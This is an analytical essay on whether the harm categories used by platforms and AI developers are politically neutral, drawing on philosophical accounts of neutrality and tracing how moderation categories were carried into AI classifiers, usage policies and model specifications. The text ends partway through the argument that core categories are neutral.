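# Are Harm Categories for AI Behaviour Politically Neutral?

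## What a harm taxonomy is and what political neutrality would mean

A harm taxonomy is a list of defined categories of harm that a company uses to decide what to remove from a social media platform or what an AI model should refuse to produce. Typical categories are hate speech, violence, sexual content and self-harm. Companies often present these lists as politically neutral safety measures. Whether they are neutral matters because a small number of companies write the lists for products that very many people use to read, write and study. Microsoft, for instance, offers its taxonomy as part of Azure AI Content Safety, a service that other businesses connect to their own applications, so Microsoft's definitions can shape what people see in other companies' products.

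Harm categories are used in content moderation, AI developers' policy documents and safety classifiers. Content moderation is the older practice, in which a platform removes, restricts or labels what its users post. AI developers write usage policies, which set out what customers may do with a model, and behaviour specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution, which describe how the model itself should behave. These documents affect when the model should refuse a user's request. A safety classifier is a model that labels text or images by harm category so that software can block them or pass them to a reviewer. To train and test a classifier, developers have people label examples, which is called annotation, and the classifier learns to reproduce their labels.

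These instruments govern different things. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, compared the definitions of 174 categories from 17 taxonomies, benchmarks and policies. All 14 categories of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, describe content, as do Microsoft's, while all 14 in Anthropic's usage policy describe what the user intends to do. A user who suspects political bias behind a refusal may be objecting either to a classifier's reaction to certain words or to a policy about users' purposes, and each would need a different remedy.

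Microsoft's list has four categories of objectionable content: hate and fairness, sexual, violence, and self-harm. A text can fall under more than one. Within each category, the classifier rates the text's severity from 0 to 7, or on a coarser scale of 0, 2, 4 and 6 if the customer prefers. "I hate cats" scores 0 for hate. Saying that one dislikes an identity group because its members are "all so aggressive" scores 3, calling all its members ugly scores 4, and demanding that they be sent back to the gas chambers scores 6.

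### Four levels at which politics can enter

Political judgement can enter such a system through the choice of categories, the definition of each category, the threshold of severity at which the rule takes effect, and the application of the rule to a particular case.

The choice of categories determines which harms a company looks for. Llama Guard has categories for defamation, intellectual property violations and false information about how elections work, none of which is among Microsoft's four. Egal and Taskin found no category in their sample for a child who tells a chatbot that another person is hurting them, and they argue that developers cannot measure or improve their models' handling of a harm that has no name. The left and right don't obviously disagree about that case, but it shows that the decision to leave a harm off the list has consequences.

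Definitions of the same harm category vary between taxonomies. Most hate speech rules forbid attacks on people for a protected characteristic, such as race or religion, but they describe the forbidden act differently. Llama Guard's category covers responses that "demean or dehumanize" people for their sensitive personal characteristics. Microsoft's covers attacks and also "discriminatory language" about an identity group. A polite argument for treating two groups unequally might therefore fall under Microsoft's definition but not Llama Guard's.

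The threshold for blocking can matter as much as the wording. On Microsoft's violence scale, the claim that physical punishment corrects bad behaviour and does children no harm is an example of severity 2, while "Some people just need to be slapped" is a 3. Parents and legislators dispute the claim about punishment, so a customer who blocks everything rated 2 or above removes one side of that dispute, while a customer who starts blocking at 4 does not. In the hate category, severity 2 includes favourable remarks about identity groups, so a very low threshold would block praise as well as prejudice.

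Application means deciding whether a particular text or image fits a category. Microsoft rates images of the "Southern Cross", the Confederate battle flag, as high severity when they are associated with obvious violence, such as guns on display. A person or classifier still has to decide whether a photograph of the flag at a rally where a few men carry rifles meets that description.

### Political and partisan

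"Political" here covers any contested question of how people should live together, and the narrower term "partisan" means favouring one party or camp. The dispute about smacking children is political even in a country where both main parties are split over it, and a rule on smacking could take a side without helping either party.

The American philosopher John Rawls defined the political more narrowly. *Justice as Fairness* (Rawls 2001) identifies it by two features. People enter political society only by birth and leave it only by death, and political power is always coercive, though in a constitutional regime it is also the power of equal citizens as a collective body. Rawls contrasts this with associations, which are voluntary in ways that the state is not. By that standard, a company's rules for its chatbot look more like the rules of a club than like laws. Anyone who wants to hold the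 company to a standard made for states needs a further premise, perhaps that customers have nowhere else to go because so few companies supply capable models, or that a government has influenced the rules.

Rawls also warned against a conception of justice that is "political in the wrong way", meaning one designed as a workable compromise between existing interests. The warning applies to harm taxonomies too. If a developer wrote its hate speech rule by giving Democrats and Republicans each half of what they asked for, the rule might not be partisan, but its only basis would be the current strength of the two parties.

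### Neutrality of aim, justification and effect

Philosophers developed their accounts of neutrality for a state dealing with citizens who hold rival "conceptions of the good", meaning ideas of what makes a life worth living. Patten's definitions in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012) are precise enough to borrow if we replace "conception of the good" with "political side" and "policy" with "rule".

A state breaches neutrality of aim when it adopts a policy in order to make a particular conception of the good more or less successful. A harm rule is therefore neutral in aim if the people who write it do not intend it to help or hurt any political side. This is hard to check from outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* notes that state officials' aims are not always visible and that officials may act from several motives at once. This applies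 at least as well to a company's policy team.

Partly because of this, some philosophers look instead at the reasons officials give in public. A policy breaches neutrality of justification when the fundamental reason for it involves a judgement about the worth of a particular conception of the good. A harm rule fails this test if the reasons behind it presuppose one side's contested values. Rawls's followers try to pass the test with what he called public reasons. *Democracy, Religion & Public Reason* (Freeman, 2020) explains that these reasons rest on interests all citizens share as free and equal persons, such as security, basic liberties and a range of opportunities.

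Patten thinks that tests of aim and justification classify too many policies as neutral. In his example, legislators make the majority's religion the official one because they expect this to strengthen the state's authority. They have no opinion on whether the religion is true. Neither their aim nor their reason favours the religion as such, yet most people would call the policy plainly non-neutral. Similarly, a platform might suppress one party's slogans because advertisers dislike appearing beside them. Even if its managers cared only about revenue, the party's supporters would have a fair complaint.

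Neutrality of effect has the opposite problem, because almost no policy satisfies it. A policy is not neutral in this sense if it makes one conception of the good more or less successful, relative to a suitable baseline, and the state does nothing to offset this for rival conceptions. Patten observes that even the basic liberties fail this test, because boring and unpopular ways of life are harder to sustain where people are free to leave them. His argument draws partly on Will Kymlicka's *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* (1989), which defends liberal theory against the charge that it favours individualistic ways of life. Klosko reports in *Rawls's Public Reason and American Society* that Rawls claimed neutrality of aim for his theory but disclaimed neutrality of procedure and effect. Freeman likewise sees no feasible way to make laws neutral in their effects on religion. But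 he adds that unequal burdens can still be unfair, as when a school or army bans all religious headgear and the ban falls on minorities whose faith gives headgear great significance.

Choosing a "suitable baseline" is difficult, as the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) sets out his argument. For Raz, being neutral means helping or hindering the parties equally, and doing so for the sake of that equality. He imagines a war between Ethiopia and Somalia in which Uruguay, which has no ties with either side, could supply a useful commodity that only one of them lacks. If withholding it counts as hindering that country, Uruguay must start sending supplies to stay neutral, but on the ordinary understanding, sending them would end its neutrality. Raz concluded that different baselines give conflicting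 verdicts and that reason does not favour one baseline over the others. Wojciech Sadurski replied that the baseline is what the warring parties could rationally expect from outsiders, but Iwasa answers that rational expectations vary with people's assumptions.

Moderation disputes have the same problem. Suppose a platform removes twice as many posts from one party's supporters as from the other's, and the first group breaks the rule twice as often. The effect is lopsided if the standard is equal numbers of removals but even if the standard is equal treatment of rule-breaking posts, so both parties can cite correct figures.

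Neutrality is even harder with more than two sides, as Iwasa shows with an example. If one citizen wants −4 units of a good and another wants 6, the state can supply 1, which is equally far from both. If a third citizen wants exactly 1, no amount is equally far from all three. The same problem arises when three camps each want a severity threshold set at a different level.

Patten himself proposes a further standard, neutrality of treatment, which requires the state's policies to be equally accommodating to rival conceptions, whatever the results. Suppose a town opens a field to any group that wants to play a team sport. The many softball players benefit at once and the few cricketers still cannot raise a side, but the town has given both the same right. A hate speech rule that protects every religion in the same words is similar. Tahzib (2019), in an Oxford doctoral thesis, treats neutrality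 as having dimensions of intention, justification and consequence rather than choosing a single test. Because specialists disagree this much, calling a harm category "neutral" is an incomplete claim unless the speaker says in which sense.

### One post at all four levels

Suppose someone posts that their country should bar all members of a certain religion from entering. The post contains no slur and no threat.

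The choice of categories determines whether any rule could apply to the post. A taxonomy limited to violence, sexual content and self-harm would not cover it. If the taxonomy has a hate category, the result depends on how that category is defined. The proposal treats people differently because of their religion, so it could fall under Microsoft's "discriminatory language". It is less clear that it demeans or dehumanises anyone, as Llama Guard's wording requires, and a supporter would call it an immigration policy. If the post had named a nationality instead of a religion, many readers would see it as an ordinary proposal about visas, so much depends on which characteristics the definition protects and whether it makes an exception for border policy.

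The threshold is no easier to settle. Microsoft's severity 3 covers prejudiced or judgemental characterisation and negative sentiment, which may be all that an annotator finds in the post. Severity 6 includes appeals to take action against an identity group because of its attributes, and a ban on entry is such an action, although Microsoft's example at that level is the demand about the gas chambers. On the coarser scale, the two readings score 2 and 6, near opposite ends. Applying the category also depends on context. The post's author may be a candidate for office setting out a manifesto, or a journalist quoting one. A user may ask an AI model to draft a speech in favour of the ban, or to summarise the best arguments on each side for a school debate. Reviewers may also apply a neutrally worded rule unevenly, removing the post when it names one religion and leaving it up when it names another.

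Now suppose that the platform removes the post under a rule against calls to exclude people because of their religion. The rule is neutral in aim, because its drafters wanted to protect religious minorities from intimidation and gave no thought to elections. If only one party campaigns for such bans, the rule burdens that party's supporters more than their opponents and is not neutral in effect. Whether its justification is neutral is open to argument. The drafters might appeal to the equal standing of citizens of every faith, a value that Freeman counts among those a democracy can ask everyone to accept. A supporter of the ban can accept that value too, and reply that citizens owe equal standing to one another and not to foreigners who wish to come in. If the rule needs the stronger premise that a state must not select immigrants by religion, its justification takes a side in the dispute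 that the post is about.

The opposite failure is also possible. A company that fears accusations of bias might lower the threshold for removing the opposing party's posts until removals on both sides match. It would then have set out to remove more of one side's posts than before, and it would treat two people who wrote equally harsh things differently because of their politics.

There are three main views on how well harm taxonomies meet these standards. The first is that a core of the categories is politically neutral, whether or not the rest are. The second is that no harm category is neutral, including those that seem obvious. The third is that developers cannot achieve full neutrality but can approximate it, mainly through fair procedures for writing and applying the rules.

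## How content moderation categories became rules for AI models

Social media companies developed most of the familiar harm categories before AI developers needed rules for chatbots. AI developers adopted these categories, with changes, through reused classifiers, borrowed phrases and employees who moved between the two industries. The evidence for this is stronger in some cases than in others. Some developers have named their sources, and some texts match so closely that copying is the most likely explanation. Other lists merely resemble each other, which may only mean that the companies faced the same laws and complaints.

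### The platforms' own rules

Ziad Reslan, who works on product policy at OpenAI, gave a Harvard class on AI safety a short history of content moderation. According to a write-up by Yang and Crosier Samuel, two students in the class, moderation emerged as a field around 1996, after the US Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which freed companies from liability for what their users posted. Platforms still had reasons to moderate. They had to obey laws such as those on child sexual abuse material, they wanted to keep users who would leave if they met hate speech and harassment, and many needed pages where advertisers would pay to appear.

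Kate Klonick, a legal scholar, interviewed former platform employees for *The New Governors* (2018). She describes Facebook's moderators in 2009 working from about a page of things to delete, such as Hitler and naked people, and otherwise taking down whatever made them feel bad. Dave Willner and Jud Hoffman replaced this with detailed written rules because a large and varied workforce could not apply gut feeling consistently. Nicole Wong, a lawyer at Google, oversaw policy for YouTube, and Alexander Macgillivray, also a lawyer, oversaw it at Twitter. Klonick concludes that American lawyers steeped in the First Amendment shaped the rules at all three companies, even where they did not import its doctrines directly.

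The hate category departs from American constitutional law, since the First Amendment protects most hate speech from government punishment. The lawyers' influence is clearer in the default rule that users may post anything the company has not listed as an exception. That default also comes from a political tradition, and a drafter trained in a country that criminalises incitement to hatred might have chosen a different one.

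By the late 2010s, platforms had settled on similar categories. Tarleton Gillespie's *Custodians of the Internet* (2018) finds the same subjects in many platforms' guidelines, including sexual content, graphic violence, harassment, hate speech, self-harm and illegal activity. Companies had often expanded their rules after a public controversy. According to Yang and Crosier Samuel, Reslan told the class that platforms strengthened their discrimination policies after Gamergate, an online campaign that involved the harassment of women, and enforced hate speech rules more strictly after the Unite the Right rally of white supremacists. Both controversies were largely American, but the rules applied to users everywhere. This history doesn't show that the categories are partisan, because a rule that began as a response to one country's controversy can still have a justification that people on both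 sides accept.

### From scoring comments to scoring models

Written rules need people to apply them, but by the mid-2010s platforms and publishers had more comments than people could read. In 2017 Google and its subsidiary Jigsaw released Perspective, a classifier that scores comments. The appendix to the audit by Egal and Taskin lists its six attributes: toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat. Perspective defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that would probably make people leave a discussion. While Facebook's rules listed forbidden material, Perspective estimated how a remark would affect others in the conversation.

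Researchers soon used Perspective to score text written by language models. In *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), Samuel Gehman and colleagues gave models the beginnings of sentences and scored what the models wrote next. This is a documented reuse of the classifier itself, with its definition unchanged. They applied a score meant to predict whether readers would leave a discussion to text that no other reader had seen.

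Google's safety filters for its Gemini models also seem to draw on categories written for comment moderation. Perspective defines an identity attack as "Negative or hateful comments targeting someone because of their identity". The Gemini filter for harassment covers "Negative or harmful comments targeting identity and/or protected attributes". The word "comments" suits a newspaper website better than a model's output. The Gemini filter for hate speech covers content that is "rude, disrespectful, or profane", which is close to Perspective's definition of toxicity. Both products come from Google, so shared drafting is likely, although the definitions cite no source. Rude language that Perspective would label toxic counts as hate speech under the Gemini wording, even if it mentions no group.

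OpenAI built its own classifier, which Todor Markov and colleagues described in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022). The Allen Institute for AI's catalogue, *Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models*, summarises the classifier's five main categories as sexual, hateful, violent, self-harm and harassment. All five are also standard headings in platforms' content rules, but the wording is stronger evidence of a connection. OpenAI's early documentation said the violence category included content that "glorifies violence or celebrates the suffering or humiliation of others". Facebook's Community Standards had used the same ten words a few years earlier to explain why the company removed graphic posts.

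Willner, who had helped write Facebook's rules, later led trust and safety at OpenAI from 2022 to 2023. His move shows how platform experience could reach an AI developer, but it doesn't establish who wrote the definition or whether anyone consulted Facebook's text while writing it.

The current list, in OpenAI's *Moderation* guide for software developers, has 13 categories. Most are still familiar from twelve years of platform practice, because 11 are divisions of the original five, such as hate and threatening hate. The other two cover advice on committing illicit acts, with or without violence, and OpenAI's example is "how to shoplift". Platforms also ban instructions for crime, but such advice is a much more common problem for a system that answers questions. OpenAI has dropped the old phrase about suffering and humiliation, and the violence category now covers any content that depicts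 death, violence or physical injury.

OpenAI illustrates that definition with a frame from a war film, which its classifier scores at about 0.86 for violence. The score is the classifier's confidence that the image belongs in the category, whereas Microsoft's scale measures severity. OpenAI tells customers to use scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic decisions to block. It also warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful material. Customers therefore still have to decide whether the subject the classifier identifies is acceptable.

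### Llama Guard and the MLCommons list

Meta released the first Llama Guard in December 2023 with six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. For later versions, Meta adopted the hazard list drawn up by MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, as it acknowledges in its model cards. But Meta is a member of MLCommons, so its own ideas may also have influenced the list.

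The definitions that Egal and Taskin collected show how much Meta took. AILuminate 1.0, the MLCommons benchmark, has 12 categories:

- violent crimes, nonviolent crimes and sex-related crimes
- child sexual exploitation
- suicide and self-harm
- indiscriminate weapons
- intellectual property
- defamation
- hate
- privacy
- specialised advice
- sexual content

Llama Guard 3 and 4 have all 12, plus elections and the abuse of code interpreters (tools that let a model run programs). The discarded list also influenced NVIDIA's Aegis taxonomy, whose categories for illegal weapons, controlled substances and criminal planning have names close to three of Meta's originals.

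Both lists omit much of the platform vocabulary. Neither has a category called harassment, bullying or profanity, and several of the category names are legal terms. Defining a category in terms of crime leaves part of the political judgement to whoever writes the criminal law. This may make the list look less like one company's opinion, but it doesn't remove the judgement, because legislatures disagree about what should be a crime.

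The categories also differ in whether they cover depictions of violence. OpenAI's violence category does, so it includes a description of a battle. Llama Guard's category for violent crimes covers responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse" them, which would normally exclude such a description. Platforms worried about depiction because users could come across a gruesome video while scrolling. For a model that answers requests, the main worry is that it might help someone commit a violent crime, and Llama Guard's wording fits that worry better.

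### Usage policies

AI developers borrowed the usage policy, which binds customers by contract, from older services. Klyman notes in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* that public computers, websites and social media platforms had long had such policies. In 2024 he examined the policies of 30 AI developers, 19 of them based in the United States. These policies commonly prohibited explicit, fraudulent, deceptive and abusive content, and the abusive content included harassment and hate speech. Platforms have similar policies and categories, but that doesn't prove that any one developer copied a particular platform.

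Developers disagreed more about politics. OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Midjourney explicitly prohibited uses such as campaigning or lobbying, while Google, Meta and Eleven Labs did not. Their policies also differed on eating disorders and weapons. Users could learn little about how these policies worked in practice. Klyman cites a 2023 index of ten leading developers, of which only three disclosed how they enforced their policies and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them.

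The policies also influenced training, so terms written for customers became rules for models. OpenAI reported that it had reduced the amount of material in GPT-4's training data that violated its usage policies, including some erotic content, and had then trained the model to refuse certain requests. The risks Meta tried to reduce in Llama 2 closely matched the prohibitions in the model's licence. But Klyman points out that the match is incomplete, since many developers train their models to be polite but do not forbid users to generate impolite text.

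The language of Anthropic's policies has moved away from its platform origins. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) was organised by type of content, with headings such as "Violent, hateful, or threatening content", and one clause prohibited encouraging "hate speech". By June 2024 Anthropic had a heading phrased as an instruction, "Do Not Incite Violence or Hateful Behavior". The heading remains in Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, whose present text took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, which tracks changes to the document. The hate clauses no longer use the term "hate speech" and instead prohibit using the product to promote hateful behaviour or to engage in or promote discrimination.

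The 2026 policy keeps the 2023 policy's instruction to users not to "celebrate the suffering of" individuals. The wording resembles the phrase Facebook and OpenAI had shared, although a match of three or four common words is much weaker evidence of borrowing than a match of ten. Other parts of the policy have no obvious source in platform rules, including a ban on sustained and needless cruelty towards Anthropic's own models.

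Anthropic's rules on politics have also changed. In 2023 it barred businesses from using its products for political campaigning or lobbying. Its 2026 election rules prohibit false information about candidates and voting, fake messages from officials, voter intimidation and the disruption of elections, but not campaigning in general. A campaign for either party may now use Claude to write its leaflets, provided it does not deceive anyone. The political judgement is therefore about what counts as misleading rather than what counts as campaigning.

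### What AIR 2024 found in company and government rules

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) is the most systematic comparison of these documents. It covers 16 company policies from nine developers, and eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China. The researchers read every line by hand, grouped passages about the same risk and gave each group a common name. They then arranged 314 specific risks under 45 broader categories, grouped those categories into 16 sets, and the sets into four. They did not use language models, because a model might have invented a category.

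OpenAI, for example, prohibited tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified professional. Google's policy for its Gemma models prohibited the unlicensed practice of a profession, and also mentioned accountants. The researchers treated both as the same broad risk and recorded accounting separately. This is reasonable, but such decisions created some of the overlap in the finished taxonomy.

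Of the 314 risks in the taxonomy, 132 (42%) come from combining categories. The researchers paired each type of discriminatory activity with each of 20 protected characteristics to get 60 risks, and paired privacy violations with types of data to get another 72. These combinations are useful for testing a model thoroughly, but they don't mean that companies had listed 132 separate prohibitions.

To compare companies, the researchers combined the 16 documents into 13 sets. Every set mentioned harassment, the two privacy categories and other unlawful activity. All but one mentioned the celebration of suffering, paid sexual content and child sexual abuse material. Only two companies, DeepSeek and Baidu, had rules on offensive language. Rudeness, which is central to Perspective's definition of toxicity, had therefore spread to tests and filters, but few companies prohibited it in their contracts.

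The companies agree less on the specific rules under each heading. *AIR 2024* divides harassment into 11 forms, such as threats, trolling and doxxing (publishing someone's private details), but no company named more than six. Under the celebration of suffering, Cohere prohibited belittling victimhood, Mistral prohibited denying events such as the Holocaust, and DeepSeek and Baidu prohibited making acts of aggression look good. Governments and political movements may disagree bitterly about which wars count as aggression, so a shared heading can cover rules with very different political consequences. The sample is also biased towards agreement, because the researchers left out Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba and 01.AI, whose policies were too general to analyse.

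Governments overlapped on a different set of subjects. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* counts seven categories common to all three jurisdictions, but names ten. They include automated decisions, privacy violations, misrepresentation and discriminatory activities, but not hate or harassment. The study covered only rules on AI and data, so this doesn't show that governments are indifferent to hate speech, which many regulate through other laws. President Trump also revoked the American document, an executive order, in January 2025. Still, the comparison makes it unlikely that developers took their harassment and hate categories from a common body of AI regulation, and the older platform rules are a more likely source. China is an exception, since DeepSeek and Baidu's bans on undermining the state closely follow official guidance there.

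### Behaviour specifications

OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024 and announced it in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024). The document consists mostly of instructions to the model, unlike a usage policy. The October version of *Model Spec* (2025) begins with general principles on human safety and human rights, then explains how the model should rank conflicting instructions, and only then turns to particular kinds of behaviour.

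Some of the rules in OpenAI's Model Spec cover familiar subjects of platform moderation. The essay *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarises the February 2025 version, which included rules to avoid hateful content directed at protected groups, not to engage in abuse and not to contribute to violent extremist agendas. It also had a rule against the targeted manipulation of political views, which reflects a worry about what a persuasive model could do. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI presented the same revision as a commitment to intellectual freedom "without arbitrary restrictions", with guardrails against real harm.

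The hate rule belonged to the highest level of authority. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company renamed that level "Root" in September 2025 and placed it above the instructions of businesses and users. None of the update summaries from then until the latest, dated August 18, 2026, mentions a change to the hate rule, although they leave out minor edits.

Anthropic has been the most explicit about borrowing from platform rules. *SpecEval* (2025) describes how the company trains its models against a "constitution" of behavioural principles. In the original method, a model criticised and revised its own answers using such principles, and was then trained further on a model's judgements about which answers followed them best. Anthropic's post *Claude's Constitution* (2023) listed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service among the sources of the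 principles. Anthropic drew on Apple's terms for a principle that favoured answers with less objectionable, offensive, unlawful, deceptive or harmful content. It explained that platform guidelines addressed problems that real users had encountered online and that a declaration from 1948 could not have foreseen.

Anthropic's later constitution, published in January 2026, relies much less on such lists. It has a short set of absolute prohibitions, on matters such as mass-casualty weapons and child sexual abuse material, but hate is not among them. For most other requests, the model is supposed to weigh the likely harms and benefits. This approach departs from the platform practice of writing ever more detailed rules, which Facebook had adopted so that thousands of moderators would reach the same decision. It also makes it harder for outsiders to predict which hateful requests the model will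 refuse.

### Hate in four documents

The hate category is the best test of what survived the move from content moderation to rules for AI models, because every kind of document has a version of it. The platform rule used here is Meta's Hateful Conduct policy, as revised in January 2025.

| Document | What the rule covers | Characteristics it names | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Hateful Conduct policy | Direct attacks on people, but not on concepts or institutions | Race, ethnicity, caste, national origin, religious affiliation, disability, serious disease, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation | Quoting an attack in order to condemn or report it; commentary on immigration policy |
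| Moderation classifier, OpenAI | Content that expresses, incites or promotes hate | Race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status, caste | None in the definition |
| Usage policy, Anthropic | Promoting hateful behaviour; engaging in or promoting discrimination | Race, ethnicity, religion, national origin, gender, sexual orientation, caste, disability; other attributes may count | None in the clause |
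| Model Spec, as summarised in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* | Hateful content directed at protected groups | None in the rule's heading | A separate rule allows the model to transform text supplied by the user |

The lists of characteristics are very similar. All three documents that name any include caste, even though most American discrimination law doesn't mention it. The similarity suggests that the companies drew on shared policy language, but laws and campaigners in several countries could also have led each company to the same list. Anthropic's list has changed. The 2023 version didn't name caste or disability, though it ended with "any other identifying trait", and it used "nationality" where the present policy uses "national origin". National origin usually refers to where a person or their ancestors came from, while nationality can also mean citizenship, which immigration laws have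 to take into account.

None of the lists includes political affiliation. OpenAI says its classifier counts hateful content aimed at unlisted groups, such as chess players, as harassment, so abuse of Conservatives or socialists would count as harassment rather than hate. The distinction matters because a customer who blocks hate at a low score and harassment only at a high one will protect religious groups more strictly than political ones.

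The rules differ most in what they forbid. A politician might ask a model to draft, in measured language, the speech from the previous section in favour of barring all members of a religion from entering the country. OpenAI's classifier might find no hate in the text. Anthropic's policy concerns what the user is doing, and the politician is arguably promoting a discriminatory practice on the basis of religion, even if the prose is calm. Under the Model Spec, the answer would depend on whether such a proposal is itself hateful. The same category name could thus lead to different results, and Anthropic's policy might restrict this speech the most even though it no longer mentions hate speech.

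Exceptions have changed even more. A platform can consider why someone published a post, so Meta excuses people who quote an attack to condemn it. OpenAI's classifier definition has no such exception, so the customer must supply one. Anthropic's policy protects clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction in its rule on impersonation, but not in its hate clauses. Anthropic may also agree to different restrictions with some government customers. The Model Spec's rule on transforming text covers a situation that platforms rarely meet, such as when a historian pastes in a racist pamphlet and asks for a translation, and the model only changes the language of hateful text the historian already has.

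### Hosting speech and writing it

Reslan's talk to the Harvard class is useful testimony about how an AI company's policy staff understand this inheritance. He began with social media, moved on to generative AI and treated the experience of platforms as relevant to both. But Yang and Crosier Samuel, whose notes paraphrase him, do not report him saying that OpenAI copied its categories. Their notes also qualify the comparison with platforms. People expect a good deal of moderation on Facebook, where users share posts with one another, but none in Google Docs, where someone may type a hateful sentence in private. A chatbot falls somewhere between the two because its users expect privacy, but the system helps to create the text and they may publish it afterwards.

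Facebook can host a racist joke without having written it, but when an AI model composes one, the developer's own product has produced the words. This gives the developer a reason for restraint that a platform lacks, and it can refuse without preventing users from writing their own jokes. However, rules for models also affect people much earlier, while they are still thinking or drafting. A novelist trying out a bigot's dialogue, or a student preparing the side of a debate that they oppose, may never intend to publish any of it.

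AI moderation is also harder for users to see. Appel (2024), in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, compares the two technologies feature by feature. Platforms usually act after a post has appeared, and its author can often tell that it was removed. AI developers build much of their moderation into the model before the user asks anything, so the user may get a bland or incomplete answer without realising that a rule shaped it. Appel regards most of the differences as matters of degree, and thinks that AI companies can learn from the platforms' experience with transparency and outside oversight. That seems right for explaining decisions, but users who never notice a decision have no reason to ask for an explanation.

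Refusing a request is becoming less distinct from answering it. In September 2025 OpenAI changed the Model Spec's recommended style from refusal to "safe completion", which it expected to make answers near a safety boundary more helpful and transparent. When a platform removes a post, nothing replaces it, but a model can write a milder version, answer the harmless part of a question or add a warning. Each of these requires judging which part of the request was objectionable.

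Some of the original reasons for the categories apply poorly to private conversations with a model. Facebook removed posts that celebrated suffering partly because they might discourage other people from taking part, and Perspective defined toxicity by the risk that people would leave the discussion. A private conversation with a model has no other participants to drive away. Advertisers may still object to some content, since OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in 2026, but their discomfort is a weak basis for a rule about what someone may draft in private. A developer that keeps a platform's category therefore needs its own justification, such as the harm the text could do outside the conversation. Whether the category is neutral in justification depends on that new reason, even if the wording still comes from the platform.

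## The case that core harm categories are neutral

Death threats frighten socialists and conservatives equally, so a rule against such threats seems to protect both. The view that core harm categories are neutral builds on cases like this. The argument for neutrality is better when it covers only threats, incitement to violence and a few other categories. Companies have usually made the broader claim that none of their rules is political, which is hard to defend.

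### What companies have said about their rules

In September 2018 Jack Dorsey, then chief executive of Twitter, testified before a committee of the US House of Representatives. According to PBS's *Read CEO Jack Dorsey's full testimony on Twitter and political bias* (2018), critics had accused the company of censoring political content and of being slow to remove hateful rhetoric. In his written *Testimony of Jack Dorsey* (2018), Dorsey replied that Twitter "does not use political ideology to make any decisions", including when ranking posts or enforcing rules. In his spoken *Opening Statement to the House Energy and Commerce Committee* (2018), he extended the claim to the rules themselves. He said Twitter distinguished people's opinions from their behaviour and acted against behaviour intended to silence others or interfere with their rights.

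Carlos Monje, Twitter's director of public policy, repeated the claim to a Senate subcommittee the following April. He said that Twitter's rules were "not based on ideology or a particular set of beliefs" but on behaviour (Monje, 2019, *Testimony of Carlos Monje*). He called this approach "a robust defense against bias" because it required Twitter to define bad conduct instead of objecting to particular language.

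The distinction works well for rules such as a ban on registering dozens of accounts at once, which software can detect without reading a word the person writes. It works badly for hate speech, because a reviewer has to read the words to know whether anyone has broken the rule. One of Monje's own examples also depended on language. Twitter had delayed an advertisement in which the Republican politician Marsha Blackburn referred to ending the "sale of baby body parts" by Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions. Users had reported it as inflammatory. Twitter reversed the decision on appeal, partly because the disputed words were a small part of the advertisement, and apologised. "Inflammatory" is a much vaguer standard than "threatening", so the case is stronger evidence against Twitter's claim about all its rules than against a claim about threats.

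Dorsey also cited an analysis by Twitter's data scientists of posts by members of Congress from several weeks that summer, 10,272 by Democrats and 7,981 by Republicans. After adjusting for factors such as the number of followers, they found no statistically significant difference in how many views a post from each party received. This is evidence about ranking, and it does not show whether the rules on abuse removed more posts from one side. Dorsey conceded that a model built without deliberate bias can still produce biased results. Although Twitter's software considered only behaviour, it had recently left 600,000 accounts out of search suggestions because of what their followers did, which he admitted was unfair.

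Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told senators in April 2018 that he wanted Facebook to be a platform for all ideas. In January 2025, when Meta loosened its rules on hate, he said that its restrictions on subjects such as immigration and gender were out of touch with mainstream opinion. *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* (2025), Meta's announcement of the changes, said that its automated systems would focus on illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. Meta came close to admitting that some of its rules favoured one side, but it kept a core set that it considered neutral.

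AI developers' statements about neutrality are mostly about how their models discuss politics. OpenAI says in *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs* (2025) that ChatGPT should not be biased in any political direction, and Anthropic describes a similar aim in *Measuring Political Bias in Claude* (2025). Neither company was testing whether its list of prohibited harms was neutral. But alongside the February 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI promised guardrails against real harm, and that promise assumes a developer can identify real harm without taking a political side.

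### The argument in steps

The argument for that assumption has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some acts injure people whatever their politics.
2. A rule can describe such an act without naming a political side.
3. The law in most countries already forbids the worst of these acts.
4. Enforcing the rule is therefore no more partisan than enforcing a law against assault.

Suppose a user asks a model to write a letter telling a local councillor that her house will burn if she votes for a new mosque. Another user asks for a letter that makes the same threat to a councillor who plans to vote against it. A rule against writing threats of violence covers both requests, and the developer can apply it without any opinion about the mosque.

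This rule has strong legal support. Even in the United States, where the constitution protects most hateful speech, the government may punish true threats and incitement to imminent lawless action. Legal support for a wider rule is weaker. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most countries have joined, requires them to ban the promotion of hatred based on nationality, race or religion when it incites people to discriminate, to be hostile or to use violence. The United States ratified the treaty but entered a reservation to that requirement on free speech grounds.

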